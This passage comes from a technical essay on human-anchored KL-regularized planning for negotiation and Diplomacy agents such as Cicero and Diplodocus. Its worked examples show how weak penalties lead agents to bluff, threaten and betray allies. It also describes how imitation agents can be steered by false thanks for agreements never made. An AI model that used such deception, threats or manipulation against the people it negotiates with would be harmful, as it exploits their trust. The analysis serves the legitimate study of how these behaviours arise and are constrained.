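Jacob and colleagues note that chess clones of weak players seem to outplay the people they imitate, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. But the clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than they are, as clones of strong players tend to fall short, possibly because strong players plan further ahead and the clone copies their moves without planning.

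The same weakness appears in Diplomacy, where a clone can blunder in positions that seldom came up in the human games. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one imitation-only agent, set to a high rating, against six copies of Cicero. It averaged 4.5% of the score, compared with an equal share of 14.3%.

Rare situations cause trouble for messages too. When Cicero planned to attack the player it was talking to, its honest intent was sometimes unlike anything in the dialogue model's training data, because people rarely reveal hostile plans. If people nearly always hide a coming attack, any KL penalty on messages will discourage an agent from being honest about one.

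Clones also learn false links between words and moves. In one position, the cloned policy gave England a roughly 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia, who wanted the army to go to Belgium, then sent England the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the clone raised the probability of a convoy to Belgium to 85%.

The researchers think this happens because people usually send such thanks after a real agreement. The clone learned that thanks and cooperation go together, but not that the agreement causes both. Anyone who discovers this can steer the clone by thanking it for things it never promised.

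Even the number of messages can mislead an imitation agent. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32% of the score, while a version that sent about four times as many messages averaged 50%. Against six copies of Cicero, which use planning in addition to imitation, the extra messages made almost no difference. The imitation agents had apparently learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they cooperated with any player who sent many messages.

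An agent that practiced against such a clone could learn to send false thanks, just as the Deal or No Deal agents learned to repeat their demands.

### All players, strong players or honest players

An anchor trained on all players has the most data, which helps in unusual positions. It also resembles the mixture of people the agent is likely to meet. But it includes everyone's bad habits. The webDiplomacy messages contain many offensive and hateful examples, though the dialogue model seldom reproduced them when set to the top rating. Filters for rude or offensive language caught only three or four out of about 1,300 raw messages from the model.

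A designer who prefers strong players can either filter out weaker players or condition the model on player rating, as Cicero's developers did. For the 4,000 games that Li and colleagues studied, the site's administrator used filtering. He or she picked out players with good records and kept games with at least four of them, so up to three of the seven players could still be weaker. Conditioning keeps all the data, but relies on the model to learn how strong players differ from weaker ones.

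Strong players negotiate differently. In Cicero's dataset, the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Li and colleagues found that eventual winners used the study's eight tactics more often than losers with the same number of supply centers, most clearly at five and six centers. Neither finding concerns honesty. An anchor based on strong players will allow more lying than one based on all players if lying helps people win, and less if a reputation for honesty helps.

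An anchor trained on honest players addresses deception more directly. Suppose that people in general make a false promise 30% of the time before an attack, and honest players do so 1% of the time. An agent that always lies in this situation would pay 1.2 nats under the general anchor and 4.6 under the honest one. Lying would still be possible if the reward were large enough. (Removing a tactic from the anchor altogether is a separate measure.)

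Honest players are hard to identify. Twelve games with self-reported lies are far too few to train a model like Cicero's, so the designer would need an indirect measure, such as the lie score or a comparison of promises with later orders. Either measure would fail to exclude players who mislead without saying anything false. Honest players may also provide few examples of how to talk to someone they are about to attack, if they mostly keep quiet then. And selecting for honesty would not remove players who pressure others, because a threat to invade may be sincere.

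A designer could use two separate clones. The first, a model of all players, would predict what partners will do, including when they will break their promises. The designer would then penalize the agent's own messages for departing from the second, a model of honest players.

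## Setting the strength of the penalty: what happens to each tactic

Once the designer has frozen an anchor, the anchor strength λ determines how far reward can shift each tactic's rate from the human rate. A short formula gives the exact shift when the agent makes a single choice against a partner whose behavior doesn't change.

### The exact solution

Let u(a) be the average payoff of tactic a with this partner, so that the expected reward is Σ π(a) · u(a). The policy that maximizes U(π), the expected reward minus the KL penalty, is

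π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(b) · exp(u(b)/λ).

Each tactic's probability is its human rate multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its payoff, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the formula gives u(a) = λ · ln[π\*(a)/τ(a)] + λ · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

U(π) = λ · ln Z − λ · D(π ‖ π\*).

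The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same argument for whole sequences of actions, so the formula also covers a conversation treated as one long choice. If the partner adapts to the agent, the payoffs change with the agent's policy, and the designer has to look for an equilibrium instead.

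If humans never use a tactic, the agent never uses it either, however high its reward. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the anchor gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. The penalty therefore never completely removes a tactic that people use.

An anchor that is nearly certain of its actions can also destabilize training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by holding the anchor's average action fixed and varying only how widely its actions spread around that average. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL term exploded, training became unstable and returns suffered. An overconfident clone of human negotiators could do similar damage. If it gives an unusual but honest opening a probability of one in a million, an agent that always uses this opening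 incurs a KL penalty of nearly 14 nats, even though a few people in the records may have used it.

### Three tactics at different strengths

In an invented negotiation with three possible openings, people make an honest offer 80% of the time, bluff 15% and threaten 5%. With a particular partner, the honest offer earns 5 points on average, the bluff 6 and the threat 6.5. An agent that copies people's frequencies earns 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 5.23 points on average.

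At λ = 1, the payoff factors are e⁵, e⁶ and e^6.5. Only their ratios matter, so dividing each by e⁵ gives 1, 2.72 and 4.48. Multiplying by the human rates gives 0.80, 0.41 and 0.22, and rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 56%, 28% and 16%. The same steps produce the other rows below. The last column is λ · ln Z, the payoff a tactic must exceed to be used more often than its human rate.

| λ | Honest offer | Bluff | Threat | Average payoff | KL (nats) | λ · ln Z |
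|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5.23 | 0 | 5.23 |
| 10 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 5.25 | 0.001 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 56% | 28% | 16% | 5.52 | 0.16 | 5.36 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 28% | 69% | 6.32 | 1.90 | 5.84 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 6.49 | 2.88 | 6.20 |
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.50 | 3.00 | 6.50 |

At λ = 10, the agent is almost indistinguishable from people and gains almost no points. At λ = 1, it gains 0.3 points, bluffs nearly twice as often as people, and threatens about three times as often.

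An agent trained on reward alone would threaten every time. The λ = 1 agent would threaten 84 percentage points less often than that, but three times as often as people do, so whether a researcher reports a decrease or an increase in threats depends on the comparison chosen.

### The threshold for amplification

Dividing the agent's rate for a tactic by the human rate gives

π\*(a) / τ(a) = exp(u(a)/λ) / Z,

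which is greater than 1 exactly when u(a) is greater than λ · ln Z. This threshold is also the best score the agent can achieve after the penalty. At λ = 1, for example, the average payoff of 5.52 minus a penalty of 0.16 leaves 5.36.

As λ increases, the threshold falls toward 5.23, the average payoff of copying people. As λ decreases, it rises toward 6.5, the payoff of the threat, which is the best tactic. The agent therefore uses the threat more often than people do at every λ. The honest offer earns 5, which is below this whole range, so the agent always uses it less often than people do. Increasing λ can bring the threat rate as close to the human rate of 5% as a designer wants, but never below it.

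The formula doesn't include honesty, so the agent can end up more or less honest than people. With the same penalty, it would be more honest if the honest offer earned 6.5 and the threat 5.

The bluff scores more than copying people does but less than the threat, so its share rises and then falls as λ decreases. The share grows while the bluff scores above the agent's current average, and it peaks at about 39% at λ ≈ 0.43, where that average reaches the bluff's 6 points. Decreasing λ further replaces bluffs with threats, and below λ ≈ 0.18 the agent bluffs less often than people do. Someone who tested only λ = 1 and λ = 0.25 would find 28% both times and might conclude that λ has no effect on bluffing. Someone who tested λ = 0.1 and counted only bluffs would find an agent that looked more honest than people, even though it threatened almost everyone.

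The penalty also preserves bluffs that gain nothing. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two options with equal rewards keep the same ratio as in the anchor, whatever the strength of the penalty. If the bluff earned 5 points, the same as an honest offer, the agent would still make 15 bluffs for every 80 honest offers, as humans do.

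### When partners walk away from threats

The threat's payoff of 6.5 might come from a practice partner that gives in too easily, like the ones in the Deal or No Deal experiments. If about 38% of real partners would walk away from a threat, leaving the agent with zero, the average payoff of a threat drops to about 4.

With this payoff, the agent makes threats less often than the human rate of 5% at every λ. Their share is 4.5% at λ = 10, 1.5% at λ = 1 and about 0.01% at λ = 0.25. The reward now discourages threats, while the penalty pulls their share back up toward the human rate, so a designer who increased λ in the hope of a gentler agent would get more threats.

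The bluff now earns the highest reward, so it takes over much of the threat's share. Its own share rises to 33% at λ = 1 and to 91% at λ = 0.25. The more realistic practice partner has stopped the agent from threatening but, at low λ, has made it bluff almost every time. To discourage bluffing too, the partner would have to detect it often enough to lower its reward.

### Reading λ against the reward scale

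The formula also gives the odds of one tactic against another:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [τ(a) / τ(b)] · exp[(u(a) − u(b)) / λ].

λ is therefore the payoff advantage that multiplies the human odds by e, or about 2.72. In the original example, people make 0.19 bluffs for every honest offer. The bluff pays 1 point more, so at λ = 1 the agent makes 0.51. At λ = 0.25, the same advantage is worth four times λ and multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55.

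GX-Chen and colleagues use this relation to find the penalty strength at which two options become equally likely, which is the difference in their payoffs divided by the difference in the logarithms of their human rates. For the bluff and the honest offer, it is 1/ln(0.80/0.15), or about 0.60. As the penalty weakens, the threat overtakes the honest offer at about 0.54 and the bluff at about 0.46. In their own simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preferred option would change at 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

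The extra payoff a tactic needs to become common depends on the logarithm of its human rate, so even a rare tactic needs only a small one. Suppose the designer switches to an anchor built from gentler negotiators, who threaten only 0.1% of the time and make honest offers instead. With the threat's payoff back at 6.5 and λ = 0.25, the agent's threat rate drops from 69% to about 4%, which is still more than 40 times the new human rate. At λ = 0.1, the agent would threaten about half the time even with the gentler anchor.

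Jacob and colleagues tested λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 in no-press Diplomacy, where an equal share of the total score is about 0.14. At λ = 0.1, a set of orders has to raise the expected score by 0.1, most of an equal share, to multiply its odds by e. At λ = 0.001, an increase of 0.001 is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value in reinforcement learning, and calculate that a reward difference of 0.1 would then make the better option more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally human-like alternative.

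Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used a coefficient of 0.001, but their main runs rewarded attempts by their profit rank instead of the profit itself. Without ties, the standardized ranks run from about −1.6 to +1.6. An attempt that earned one cent more than the next moved up a full rank, so a slightly profitable bluff could get as much extra credit as a very profitable one. The fixed-payoff formula applies only loosely to such a reward, but a penalty this small could have done little to discourage bluffing.

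A designer has to measure whether lying helps in practice, and by how much. In *PieArena* (2026), language models negotiated with one another and other models judged their honesty. Lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok-4 to about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro. A one-unit increase in the gap between two models' lie rates was associated with a 3.23-percentage-point larger share of the value being negotiated. If one unit means the whole distance from never lying to always lying, the advantage is small, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation may not be causal, and people may react differently from models. But if the advantage were real, λ = 0.1 would multiply the odds of lying by only 1.4, while λ = 0.01 would multiply them by 25.

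In a longer negotiation, the KL penalties for successive messages add up. Suppose people repeat a rejected demand 20% of the time, whatever they did before. An agent that always repeats it for five turns incurs a penalty of 5 × ln 5, or about 8 nats. An agent that always bluffs once, where people bluff 15% of the time, incurs about 1.9 nats. The penalty therefore discourages repeating a demand for many turns more than bluffing once, even if the bluff does more harm.

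### The direction of the divergence

Swapping the two policies in the penalty changes the best policy, not only the size of the penalty. With D(τ ‖ π) in place of D(π ‖ τ), GX-Chen and colleagues show that the solution becomes

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (Λ − u(a)),

where Λ is a number larger than any payoff, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This solution applies when people sometimes use the best-paying tactic. For the three-tactic example, the two directions give the following results.

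| Penalty | Honest offer | Bluff | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, D(π ‖ τ) | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| λ = 1, D(τ ‖ π) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| λ = 0.25, D(π ‖ τ) | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| λ = 0.25, D(τ ‖ π) | 13% | 7% | 80% |

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that, in general, D(τ ‖ π) penalizes an agent for giving too little probability to what the anchor supports, while D(π ‖ τ) discourages outputs that are unlikely under the anchor. This is why the agent keeps more honest offers at λ = 0.25 with D(τ ‖ π), although it also threatens more. At λ = 10, both directions give 78%, 16% and 6%. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' broader argument that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards usually matter more than the penalty's direction.

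The direction of the KL penalty matters most for a tactic that people never use, like the ultimatums in the earlier comparison with supervised updates. If the anchor has no threats, and honest offers and bluffs keep their relative proportions, the agent never threatens under D(π ‖ τ), but under D(τ ‖ π) with λ = 0.25 the best policy threatens 78% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues found that the direction of the KL divergence did not matter for their purposes, but they measured playing strength and how accurately the agents predicted human play, which are poor measures of what happens to rare tactics. Developers should also check which direction their training code uses. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, one of the two algorithms in the bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, may have estimated D(τ ‖ π) instead of the intended D(π ‖ τ).

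### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the exact solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favors it, then rescales the results to sum to one. The anchor is the prior, exp(u/λ) is the evidence, and the agent's policy is the posterior, or updated probabilities.

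Suppose we draw a negotiation at random from the human records without seeing how it opened, and someone then reports that it went well. If such a report is 2.72 times as likely after a bluff as after an honest offer, and 4.48 times as likely after a threat, the chance that the person bluffed rises from 15% to 28%. At λ = 1, the agent chooses each tactic with the same probability that the person did, given the report, so it bluffs 28% of the time.

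The agent therefore acts like a person whose negotiation is reported to have gone well, and the penalty strength λ sets how much that report counts as evidence of the tactic the person used. With a strong penalty, the report shifts the agent only modestly from ordinary human behavior, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes. With a very weak one, the report is close to proof that the person used the tactic with the highest reward. If people would do well with a given partner by bluffing, a successful negotiation is evidence of a bluff, so the agent will bluff more often than people do.

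Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why language models need the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, as in the bottom row of the three-tactic table. This happens even when the reward captures exactly what people want, so a better reward alone won't restore the variety of human behavior.

In their reading, a rule about honesty could also enter the formula through the prior. For a system that must never use a curse word, they describe multiplying the prior by 0 for any text that contains one and by 1 for all other text. A designer could treat lies the same way, but a program can detect a curse word far more easily than a lie.

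### Choosing λ with a sweep

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view currently gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ. In practice, designers build the agent at several values of λ and compare the results.

Jacob and colleagues added search to models trained to imitate human players in chess and Go. The search setting c_puct acts like λ, in that high values keep the program close to the imitation model. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly.

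| Players predicted | Clone alone | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

In every row, accuracy at predicting people first rises and then falls as the anchor weakens. People look ahead, so a little search brings the clone closer to them, and the best setting for stronger chess players gives search more influence. With some settings, the agent won over 90% of games against the clone and still predicted people better than the clone did.

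The Diplomacy sweep showed a similar pattern. It measured accuracy on 226 held-out human games and strength in 700 games against six clones. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate. Designers can therefore sometimes make an agent stronger without making it less human-like, at least as measured by prediction accuracy.

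In the three-tactic example, the honest offer is the agent's most probable opening for any λ above about 0.60. Prediction accuracy therefore stays at 80% as λ falls toward that value, even though bluffs and threats become more frequent. Accuracy drops to 15% when the bluff becomes the most probable opening, and to 5% when the threat does. A designer who tracked only accuracy would not see the change until honest offers were no longer the most probable opening.

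A sweep for a negotiation agent should therefore plot three things against λ: the average payoff (counting failed deals), human prediction accuracy, and the rate of each labeled tactic next to the human rate in similar situations. The payoffs should come from negotiations with people, or with partners that walk away about as often as people do. The values of λ should run from well above the largest payoff gap between tactics to well below the smallest, with a constant ratio between neighboring values. In the example, that means roughly 10 down to 0.1, with extra values wherever a curve bends, because the bluff's peak is otherwise easy to miss.

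Recording the KL divergence the agent reaches also helps. Training may stop long before the agent gets to the exact solution, and the stopping point can then matter as much as λ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

The designer can then set limits on the tactics and choose the λ that gives the highest payoff within those limits. With the original payoffs, a designer who accepted bluffs and threats at up to twice their human rates could lower λ to about 1.75. At that setting, the agent would bluff 22% of the time, threaten 10% of the time and earn 5.37 points, 0.15 more than it would earn by copying people. No λ would keep threats at or below their human rate, because threatening pays more than any other tactic.

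## Anchoring the planner: piKL and its extensions

The exact solution for a single agent takes each tactic's payoff as given. In a negotiation, the payoff depends on what the other side does, and that side may also be adjusting its tactics to earn more.

Suppose two negotiators open at the same moment, each with either a fair offer or a hard demand. Two fair offers lead to a deal worth 5 points to each side. If one side makes a hard demand and the other makes a fair offer, the first gets 7 points and the second gets 3. Two hard demands lead to no deal and no points. In the human records, people open with a hard demand 10% of the time.

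Against a partner who copies people, the fair offer averages 4.8 points and the hard demand 6.3. With λ = 1, the exact solution multiplies the human odds of a hard demand by e^1.5, so the agent makes hard demands 33% of the time. If the partner is the same kind of agent, it also makes hard demands 33% of the time. The hard demand then earns only 4.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the fair offer, so 33% is too high for either agent. Each policy is the best penalized reply to the other only when both agents make hard demands about 22% of the time, which is an equilibrium of the penalized game.

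Adaptation can also make a tactic more common. Suppose two allies each decide whether to keep a promise. If both keep it, they get 5 points each, and if both break it, they get 3 each. An ally who breaks it alone gets 6 and leaves the other with nothing. People break the promise 10% of the time. Against a partner who copies people, an agent with λ = 1 breaks it 27% of the time. When two such agents face each other, each breaks it 40% of the time, because an agent loses more points by keeping its promise when the other is more likely to break theirs.

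How often an agent uses a tactic depends on how its partners respond as well as on the anchor and λ, so the designer has to work out those responses too.

### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Planning algorithms can search for an equilibrium by simulating the same decision many times and adjusting every player's policy. Many of them track the regret for each action, which is how much more a player would have earned by always taking that action than by playing as it did. If both negotiators made fair offers in ten simulated rounds, each earned 5 points per round but would have earned 7 with the hard demand, so each has a regret of 20 points for the hard demand.

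Hedge, an algorithm from the 1990s, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its regret. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their work on no-press Diplomacy, write it in terms of average payoffs:

πₜ(a) ∝ exp[Qₜ₋₁(a) / κₜ₋₁].

Here Qₜ₋₁(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far. The temperature κ controls how strongly the policy favors better actions. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so players try many actions in early rounds and concentrate on the best ones later.

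piKL-Hedge, which Jacob and colleagues introduced, adds the anchor to this rule:

πₜ(a) ∝ exp{[Qₜ₋₁(a) + λ · ln τ(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ)}.

As κ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes τ(a) · exp[Q(a)/λ]. This is the exact single-agent solution, except that the payoffs now depend on partners whose policies are also changing.

### One turn of piKL-Hedge

An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. Each unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 140 trillion possible actions. To choose one, the planner goes through these steps:

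1. A policy cloned from human games proposes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each of the seven players.
2. Each simulated player draws one of its candidates at random, using its current policy.
3. For each of a player's candidates, a value network estimates the score that player would end up with if it took that action and the others did what they had drawn. (A value network is a neural network that predicts final scores from a position.)
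4. The planner adds these estimates to the running averages Q.
5. It recalculates every player's policy from the averages and the anchor, using the formula above.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, for 512 iterations in Jacob and colleagues' main experiments, and then averages each player's policies over all the iterations.

The agent draws the orders it submits from its average policy. The random draws in step 2 keep the computation manageable, since seven players with 30 candidate actions each have about 22 billion possible combinations.

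Step 1 also constrains the agent with human data, because the agent can't choose an action that isn't on the list, whatever λ is. But the list alone doesn't keep the agent human-like. SearchBot, an earlier Diplomacy agent, also chose among actions that a human clone proposed, but it had no penalty for its choices within the list. Jacob and colleagues found that its search made it much worse than the clone at predicting people. The rollouts in Deal or No Deal had the same weakness, because they could pick a rare human tactic every time.

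### Working through three iterations

The game of fair offers and hard demands is small enough to solve by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set κ to zero and have each player respond to the other's probabilities instead of to a random draw from them. Both players start at the anchor, and λ is 1.

| Iteration | Hard demands | Average so far | Value of fair offer | Value of hard demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
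| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.80 | 6.30 |
| 2 | 33% | 21.6% | 4.57 | 5.49 |
| 3 | 22% | 21.7% | 4.57 | 5.48 |

In the second iteration, both players respond to a partner who has so far behaved like a person, and both make hard demands too often. In the third, each responds to the other's average over the first two, which brings hard demands down to 22%. A fourth iteration changes almost nothing. With random draws, play takes many more iterations to settle because one chance demand early on shifts the averages a lot.

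At this equilibrium, each player earns about 4.76 points and 4.7% of negotiations end without a deal, compared with 4.95 points and 1% if both copied people. Without a penalty, in the equilibrium where both players use the same policy, they make hard demands 40% of the time, earn 4.2 points each and fail to reach a deal 16% of the time. So in this game, both players gain if both stay close to human behavior, although either would gain by being the only one to depart from it.

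### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the planner can move from the anchor. After T iterations, the average policy π̄ satisfies

D(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ (1/λ) · (R/T + M),

where R is the player's total regret, measured after the penalty, and M is an upper bound on the possible reward. With a suitable step size, R/T shrinks toward zero, which leaves M/λ.

This limit is very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, so an agent could always use a tactic that people use once in 20,000 negotiations and stay within it. In the game above, M is 7 and λ is 1, so the limit is 7 nats, but even an agent that always made hard demands would be only 2.3 nats from people. The equilibrium at 22% is 0.06 nats away. Jacob and colleagues write that the divergence converges to M/λ, but they prove only that it can't settle above that value.

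The same argument gives a more useful limit with G in place of M, where G is the average amount by which the agent outscores the anchor against the same partners. In the example, G is 0.11, so the limit is 0.11 nats. A designer can estimate G from the payoffs the planner already calculates.

Even a tight limit on the total divergence only loosely restricts how often an agent uses a rare tactic. If people use a tactic 0.1% of the time, an agent with a divergence of only 0.06 nats from human behavior could use it 2.6% of the time, 26 times as often.

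Another theorem addresses strength of play by comparing piKL-Hedge with a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, piKL-Hedge approaches policies from which neither player could gain more than λβ by switching. Here β is ln(1/τ) for the action that people use least. If people choose that action 1 time in 1,000, β is 6.9. The possible gain is then at most 0.007 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.1 it could be as much as 0.69, which is a weak guarantee when rewards run from 0 to 1.

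Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in Colonel Blotto, a two-player game of dividing coins among battlefields. Increasing λ kept the policy closer to the anchor but made it easier for an opponent to exploit.

Most negotiations don't meet the theorem's conditions, because both sides lose when talks fail. Diplomacy doesn't meet them either, because it has seven players, though their total score is fixed. In such games, Hedge guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better over the whole simulated record by committing to one fixed action.

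The game of fair offers and hard demands shows the weakness of this guarantee. Without a penalty, the simulated players could take turns making hard demands, one player per round. Each would average 5 points, and neither would have done better by always opening the same way. But if the planner then averages each player's policy separately, each makes hard demands half the time, and two players who drew their openings independently would clash in a quarter of their negotiations. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Hedge often comes close to a Nash equilibrium in the games they studied, but this isn't guaranteed in bargaining.

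Their own theorems strengthen the earlier ones by bounding regret for any positive step size and by showing that in two-player zero-sum games the latest policy converges, as well as the average. However, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/(λT). With λ = 0.0001 and T = 256 iterations, the number they used in training, this factor is about 39, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

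These results apply to the one-turn game that the planner builds from its candidates and estimated scores. If the value network overestimates the value of a betrayal, more iterations will only bring the planner closer to the wrong equilibrium.

### DiL-piKL: players who differ in λ

piKL-Hedge uses one fixed λ, but some people play much more for reward than others. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed value with a probability distribution. In this version, distributional lambda piKL or DiL-piKL, each simulated player draws a λ at every iteration and uses the policy for that value. A high λ represents a player who stays close to ordinary human habits, and a low λ represents one who pursues reward more strictly.

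The mixture also changes the probability the planner assigns to bad moves. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one is worth 5 points less in the current position. A player with λ = 1 would choose the worse move 0.7% of the time. If half the players have λ = 10 and half have λ = 1, the planner gives the worse move a probability of 19%. Its plans therefore make more allowance for partners who make mistakes or follow habits that don't suit the position.

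With the same mixture in the game of fair offers and hard demands, players with λ = 10 make hard demands 11% of the time and players with λ = 1 make them 25% of the time, for an overall rate of 18%.

### Anchoring the model of others and anchoring oneself

A planner uses λ both to predict its partners and to choose its own action, and the two values can differ. Bakhtin and colleagues distinguish the λ the agent assumes all players use from the λ it actually uses. Different combinations produce very different agents in the game of fair offers and hard demands.

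| λ attributed to others | λ the agent plays | Agent's hard demands | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | 10% | Copies people |
| 1 | 1 | 22% | piKL-Hedge |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | Ordinary equilibrium, same policy for both |
| Half 10, half 1 | 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Human-like partners, reward-driven agent |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | Best response to a human clone |

The agent in the fourth row has a fairly human-like model of its partners, who make hard demands 18% of the time, but it behaves almost the same as an agent with no anchor. The phrase "regularized toward human play" could describe either this agent or the one in the second row.

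Bakhtin and colleagues chose a similar combination for Diplodocus, their no-press Diplomacy agent. After the first turn, Diplodocus models each player's λ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and plays the policy for the lowest value, 0.0001. On the first turn, it uses higher values, from 0.01 to about 0.32, and plays the policy for 0.01, so that its openings are more varied and humanlike.

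The researchers had good reasons for the difference. An agent that works with people should respond well to how they play, and the best response to human-like partners need not be human-like. They also wanted to avoid training the agent against a plain clone, because it could learn to depend on the clone's blunders.

At λ = 0.0001, though, the penalty hardly restrains the agent's own moves. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, and an advantage of 0.001 multiplies the human odds of a move by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose people would stab an ally once in 1,000 times in some position, and the planner estimates that a stab would raise the agent's score by 0.001. Under the exact solution, the agent would stab 96% of the time.

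The temperature κ can weaken the anchor further. The piKL-Hedge formula effectively raises the human odds to the power λ/(κ + λ), so if κ is nine times λ, human odds of 1,000 to 1 count as only 2 to 1. With λ = 0.0001, κ would still be that high after 256 iterations if a player's simulated score had a standard deviation of about 0.05. A higher κ also makes the agent less sensitive to reward, so its choices become more random, but neither more ruthless nor more human.

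A good model of people can even make a harmful tactic more attractive, because a planner that better predicts when people will trust it can better time a betrayal. In the promise game, partners who trust as people do will keep their promises 90% of the time. Against them, an agent with λ = 0.1 would break its own promise nearly every time and earn 5.7 points, compared with 4.5 for keeping it.

This advantage lasts only while the other players don't know that the agent plays a low λ, which Bakhtin and colleagues explicitly assume. If a partner with λ = 1 knew that the agent would break its promise, the partner would break its own 69% of the time, and the agent's average would fall to 3.9 points. Suppliers that bargain with the same purchasing agent every month could easily come to expect broken promises, so the agent's planner should let the simulated partners anticipate the λ it really plays.

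To keep the agent itself near human rates, a designer has to raise the λ the agent plays but can leave its model of others unchanged. With the mixture of partners in the table, an agent playing λ = 1 would make hard demands 25% of the time, and one playing λ = 10 would do so 11% of the time.

### RL-DiL-piKL: anchored planning inside self-play

The planner looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value network to estimate what follows. A stab might gain a supply center now and bring retaliation for years, but the planner will avoid it only if the value network's estimates account for the retaliation. Jacob and colleagues trained their value network on human games. RL-DiL-piKL, the training method behind Diplodocus, continues the training with self-play.

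It trains a value network, which estimates scores, and a policy proposal network, which suggests actions. Both start from versions trained on human games. On each turn of a self-play game, the proposal network supplies up to 50 candidate actions per player, and DiL-piKL computes an equilibrium among them. The game continues with actions from that equilibrium, usually for a randomly chosen λ, and the results become training data for both networks.

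The value network learns from a rule of the form

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · [r + γ · Σ σ(a) · V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the estimated score from position s, α is the learning rate, r is any immediate reward and γ is the weight on future rewards. The sum runs over combinations of actions a, σ(a) is the probability of each combination in the planner's equilibrium, and s′ is the position it leads to. Suppose the network gives a position after a stab a value of 0.25, but the next turn's planning expects the victim's neighbors to attack, leaving the agent with 0.15 on average. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the estimate drops to 0.24. Over many games, the cost of retaliation can work its way back to the decision to stab. (In practice, the researchers adjust the network's weights to reduce the gap between the two sides of this rule.)

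The proposal network learns to imitate the equilibrium policies for randomly chosen values of λ, so it suggests both human-like actions and ones that pursue reward more strictly. The candidate list can therefore include an action that the original clone would never have listed, if the planner often favors that action during self-play. The anchor still penalizes the action, but only slightly when λ is tiny. At λ = 0.0001, always choosing an action that people choose once in a million times incurs a penalty of only 0.0014.

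The anchor never changes during this training, which helps keep the simulated players close to human conventions. Starting from human-trained networks doesn't have the same effect. Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent that started this way but had no anchor moved further from human play as training went on. Earlier, Jacob and colleagues found that an agent trained with no human data predicted 29.1% of human orders, while one that started from human-trained networks predicted 37.8%. They considered both results poor.

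The training data for Diplodocus's anchor included about 46,000 online games, but only the actions of players in the top half of the ratings, so the anchor reflects how stronger humans play. The data covered games with and without messages, and a setting made the model predict play without messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low learned from simulated players with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from players with values of 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer only to training. After the first turn, both versions play with the same penalty, λ = 0.0001, so any difference in how they treat their allies comes from what their networks learned.

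Adding DiL-piKL to networks trained only on human games improved the agent's results little or not at all. The large gains came from using it in both training and play.

Cicero's planner uses a version of piKL that takes messages into account. Human-anchored search also works in chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi. For Hanabi, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes using several values of λ to simulate partners of different skill, then training a separate anchored agent to play with them.

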